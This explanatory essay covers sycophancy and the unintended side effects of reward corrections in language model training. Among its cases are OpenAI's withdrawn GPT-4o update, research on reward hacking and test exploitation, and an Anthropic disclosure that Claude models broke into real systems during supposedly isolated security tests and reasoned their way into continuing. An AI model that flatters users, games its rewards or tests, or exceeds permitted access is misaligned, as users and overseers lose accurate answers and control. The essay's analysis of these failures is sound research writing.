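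OpenAI was already training on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The new signal from user ratings could help because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem when combined.

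Before launch, the new model's scores on fixed evaluation sets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its launch tests measured it. The company launched the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

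Those reactions were a poor check on this update. OpenAI's user trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and the update trained the model to earn better ratings. A more agreeable model could therefore do better in the trial even if its answers were worse.

### How far the second-best explanation fits

OpenAI's account has the outline of a second-best problem, in which improvements to parts of a reward remove a restraint on a flaw elsewhere. Simple addition could also explain it. Suppose the primary signal scores agreeing answers 0.2 points below other answers, and each of three new signals scores them 0.6 points above. Each new signal takes 10% of the total weight away from the primary one. If the model agrees half the time before training and β is 1, the approximation given earlier for a single behavior leads to these results:

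| New signals | Reward for agreeing | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 45% |
| 1 | −0.12 | 47% |
| 2 | −0.04 | 49% |
| 3 | +0.04 | 51% |

The model would pass a test of whether training made it more sycophantic if any one of the new signals were added alone, but it would fail if all three were added. Yet each signal adds the same 0.08 points to the reward for agreeing, whether or not the others are present. Their effects on true reward would interact only if each additional unit of sycophancy did more damage than the last.

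OpenAI also doesn't explain why the primary signal restrained sycophancy. If that signal penalized only mistaken agreement, the update diluted accurate information, and no errors had been offsetting each other. If it also penalized justified agreement, that error may have been offsetting the users' bias. Alternatively, the added signal may have strengthened the optimization by widening the spread of the scores.

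The separate tests don't show whether one change or a combination caused the sycophancy. If they measured sycophancy no better than the launch tests did, a single change could have caused most of the problem and still looked beneficial. The withdrawal doesn't identify the cause either, because it reversed every change at once. OpenAI has not published ablations, in which the same model is trained with one change left out at a time. Showing an interaction would also require results for each change alone, as in a two-by-two design.

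### A penalty that stops sycophancy from growing

In thumbs-up data, the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, which may make sycophancy worse. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that such data produce more sycophantic reward models than ratings from independent people do. A user with a false belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it because that answer seems right.

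They worked out when raters' preferences lead a reward model to favor agreement. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters exactly, the reward model favors agreement when the log-odds of raters preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one are positive on average. The average can be negative even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and the correcting answer 99% of the time in the tenth. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the first nine and −4.6 for the tenth. The average is −0.09, so the reward model slightly favors correction.

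Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, and scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Increasing n in best-of-n sampling made a policy more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

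Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's endorsing answers to a prompt, and $m_0$ the average over its other answers. The smallest penalty that keeps endorsement from rising above its level in the reference policy is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

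A penalty that exactly prevents a rise in sycophancy at one strength of optimization can be too weak at a higher one. Suppose the reference policy endorses the user's mistake half the time. Its endorsing answers score 0 or 2 with equal probability, and its correcting answers all score 1. Both kinds average 1, but training at β = 1 still raises endorsement to 61%, because it weights answers by the exponential of their score, which favors those that score 2. A penalty of 0.43 on endorsing answers prevents the rise. At β = 0.5, endorsement would reach 79% without a penalty, and preventing the rise takes a penalty of 0.66. A developer who lowered β to 0.5 but kept the penalty at 0.43 would end up with 61% endorsement.

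Among policies that don't increase endorsement, this penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected optimum. That doesn't guarantee good answers or prevent side effects. The penalty also can't remove sycophancy that the reference policy already has. It requires a detector for agreement with false beliefs, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with the penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

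### Features that change along with agreement

The penalty moves probability from answers that endorse a user's claim to answers that correct it, without changing the relative probabilities within either group. Any feature that differs between the groups, as length appears to, will also shift.

The study of personal disputes by Lamparth and colleagues, mentioned earlier, used 14,375 replies to Reddit posts, written by eight models from five developers. An AI judge marked 39% of the replies as endorsing the poster. After adjusting for the model and the post, these replies were 124.5 characters shorter than the rest (95% confidence interval 109 to 140). Without the adjustment for the post, they were 73 characters shorter overall, and shorter in six of the eight models.

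When sycophancy was measured by the models' one-word verdicts, the difference in length was only 15 characters, which could be due to chance. The two measures of sycophancy agreed on only 72% of the replies. Each verdict came from a different query, so it doesn't describe the reply whose length was measured.

In the example at β = 1, the penalty moves about 11% of the probability from endorsing answers to correcting ones. If the difference of 124.5 characters applied there, the average answer would become 13 characters longer, a minor side effect. A length penalty could have a larger side effect on sycophancy because it favors the shorter, endorsing replies. At about four characters per token, these are about 31 tokens shorter, so the trivia experiment's penalties of 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens would favor them by about 1.2 and 2.5 points. Sycophancy did not change significantly in that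 experiment, but the experiment measured whether the policy abandoned correct answers under pressure, not whether it endorsed bad behavior.

A model's warmth is linked to its accuracy as well as to how readily it agrees with users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten responses. They tested the models before and after this training on general trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

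The warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four sets. The increase averaged 7.4 points and ranged from 4.9 on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points.) The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when they suggested a wrong answer. Scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU barely changed except in the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points. As in the trivia experiment, a developer who relied on standard benchmarks could have missed the problem.

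Warm responses were also shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but length explained little of the increase in errors, which was still 7.0 points after adjusting for it. To check whether any change of style would have the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same responses. These models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 13-point drop to a 3-point rise, so the warm style is a more likely cause than the retraining itself.

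Neither study tested a reward correction. Lamparth and colleagues observed finished models, and Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on example responses without any reward. Their results make it plausible that changing the reward for tone or length would also affect agreement and accuracy, but the size and even the direction of the effect could differ from what they found.

### Corrections tested on several kinds of misbehavior

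*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares reward corrections by their effect on sycophancy. The paper's own method trains one policy to exploit the reward model and a classifier to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal states. It then reduces the reward of any response that the classifier flags as an exploit. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and its last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's answers to those of the starting model.

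| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 44.8 | – |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 62.3% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 62.8% |
| *ODIN* | 48.4% | 67.2 | 64.1% |
| Ensemble average | 49.8% | 66.9 | 64.1% |
| Adversarial auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 71.8% |

The KL penalty, ODIN and the ensemble lowered helpfulness by 9 to 12 points but slightly raised the win rate, so whether they did harm depends on the measure. Some of the loss in helpfulness may come from weaker optimization. PPO had raised both sycophancy and helpfulness by about 34 points, and all three corrections reversed part of each increase. ODIN, for example, kept 65% of the gain in helpfulness and 43% of the rise in sycophancy. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show how much the corrections themselves improved the balance between helpfulness and sycophancy.

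Beigi and colleagues also trained a policy only to exploit the tests in coding tasks, and its sycophancy rose by 22.5%, although nothing in its training rewarded agreement. If exploits spread between tasks, correcting the reward for code might reduce sycophancy too, which would be the opposite of bias substitution.

Consistency training reduced some flaws and worsened others. It teaches a model to respond similarly to related prompts or across repeated samples, usually by training it on its own selected answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven versions of it to models they had trained to misbehave in one of four ways. The table shows how often the methods reduced the targeted misbehavior, and the average change under one method, which makes a model's internal states on a misleading prompt match those on a neutral one.

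| Misbehavior | Runs in which it fell | Change when matching internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in a task's scoring | 63% | −55.2 points |
| Broad misconduct learned from narrow bad advice | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Relying on a misleading cue in reviews | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points |

The design doesn't show one flaw replacing another, because sycophancy rose in models already trained to be sycophantic, while the exploitation of scoring fell in other models. Lamparth and colleagues still count this as an unnamed case of bias substitution. Compliance with harmful requests is a better candidate for a side effect. It increased in 489 of 494 runs, though the average score rose only from 0.003 to 0.113.

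Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it takes much the same form from prompt to prompt, whereas exploits vary. Training on a model's own answers without selecting among them did not increase sycophancy, so the selection seems to matter. Selecting answers with the Skywork reward model from the trivia experiment produced the same overall pattern as consistency training. The result is less worrying for deployed models, because sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training but barely changed in versions with it (−0.2 points on average).

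A correction can also fix a flaw in one setting and leave it in another. Lamparth and colleagues cite research at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which safety training worked on prompts like those used in training, but misaligned behavior persisted on agentic tasks, where a model carries out a series of actions. A developer who tested only in chat would have thought the problem was solved. The fix was incomplete, but this doesn't imply that the training made the agentic behavior worse.

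### What companies' accounts can establish

A company knows which tests it ran before a launch and what the results were, so OpenAI's account is good evidence that its tests missed the sycophancy. Its explanation of the cause is weaker evidence, and OpenAI hedged it with phrases such as "may have" and "we believe". We also can't tell from such accounts how often corrections go wrong, because companies tend to explain the failures that users or investigators notice.

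Early explanations can also change. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. It first said that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, the company concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs.

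Anthropic then searched its training for the cause of this biased reasoning, which was most serious in Claude Mythos 5, but found no definitive one. Examples appeared in reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards weren't directly reinforcing them. When Anthropic experimentally added more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning, biased reasoning became less common on a separate test.

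The experiment is evidence of what reduces the behavior, and it may explain why newer Claude models do better. It doesn't identify what produced the behavior in Mythos 5 or show that correcting another flaw had made it worse. OpenAI could run a comparable experiment for the GPT-4o update by retraining the withdrawn model without the thumbs-up signal and measuring its sycophancy.
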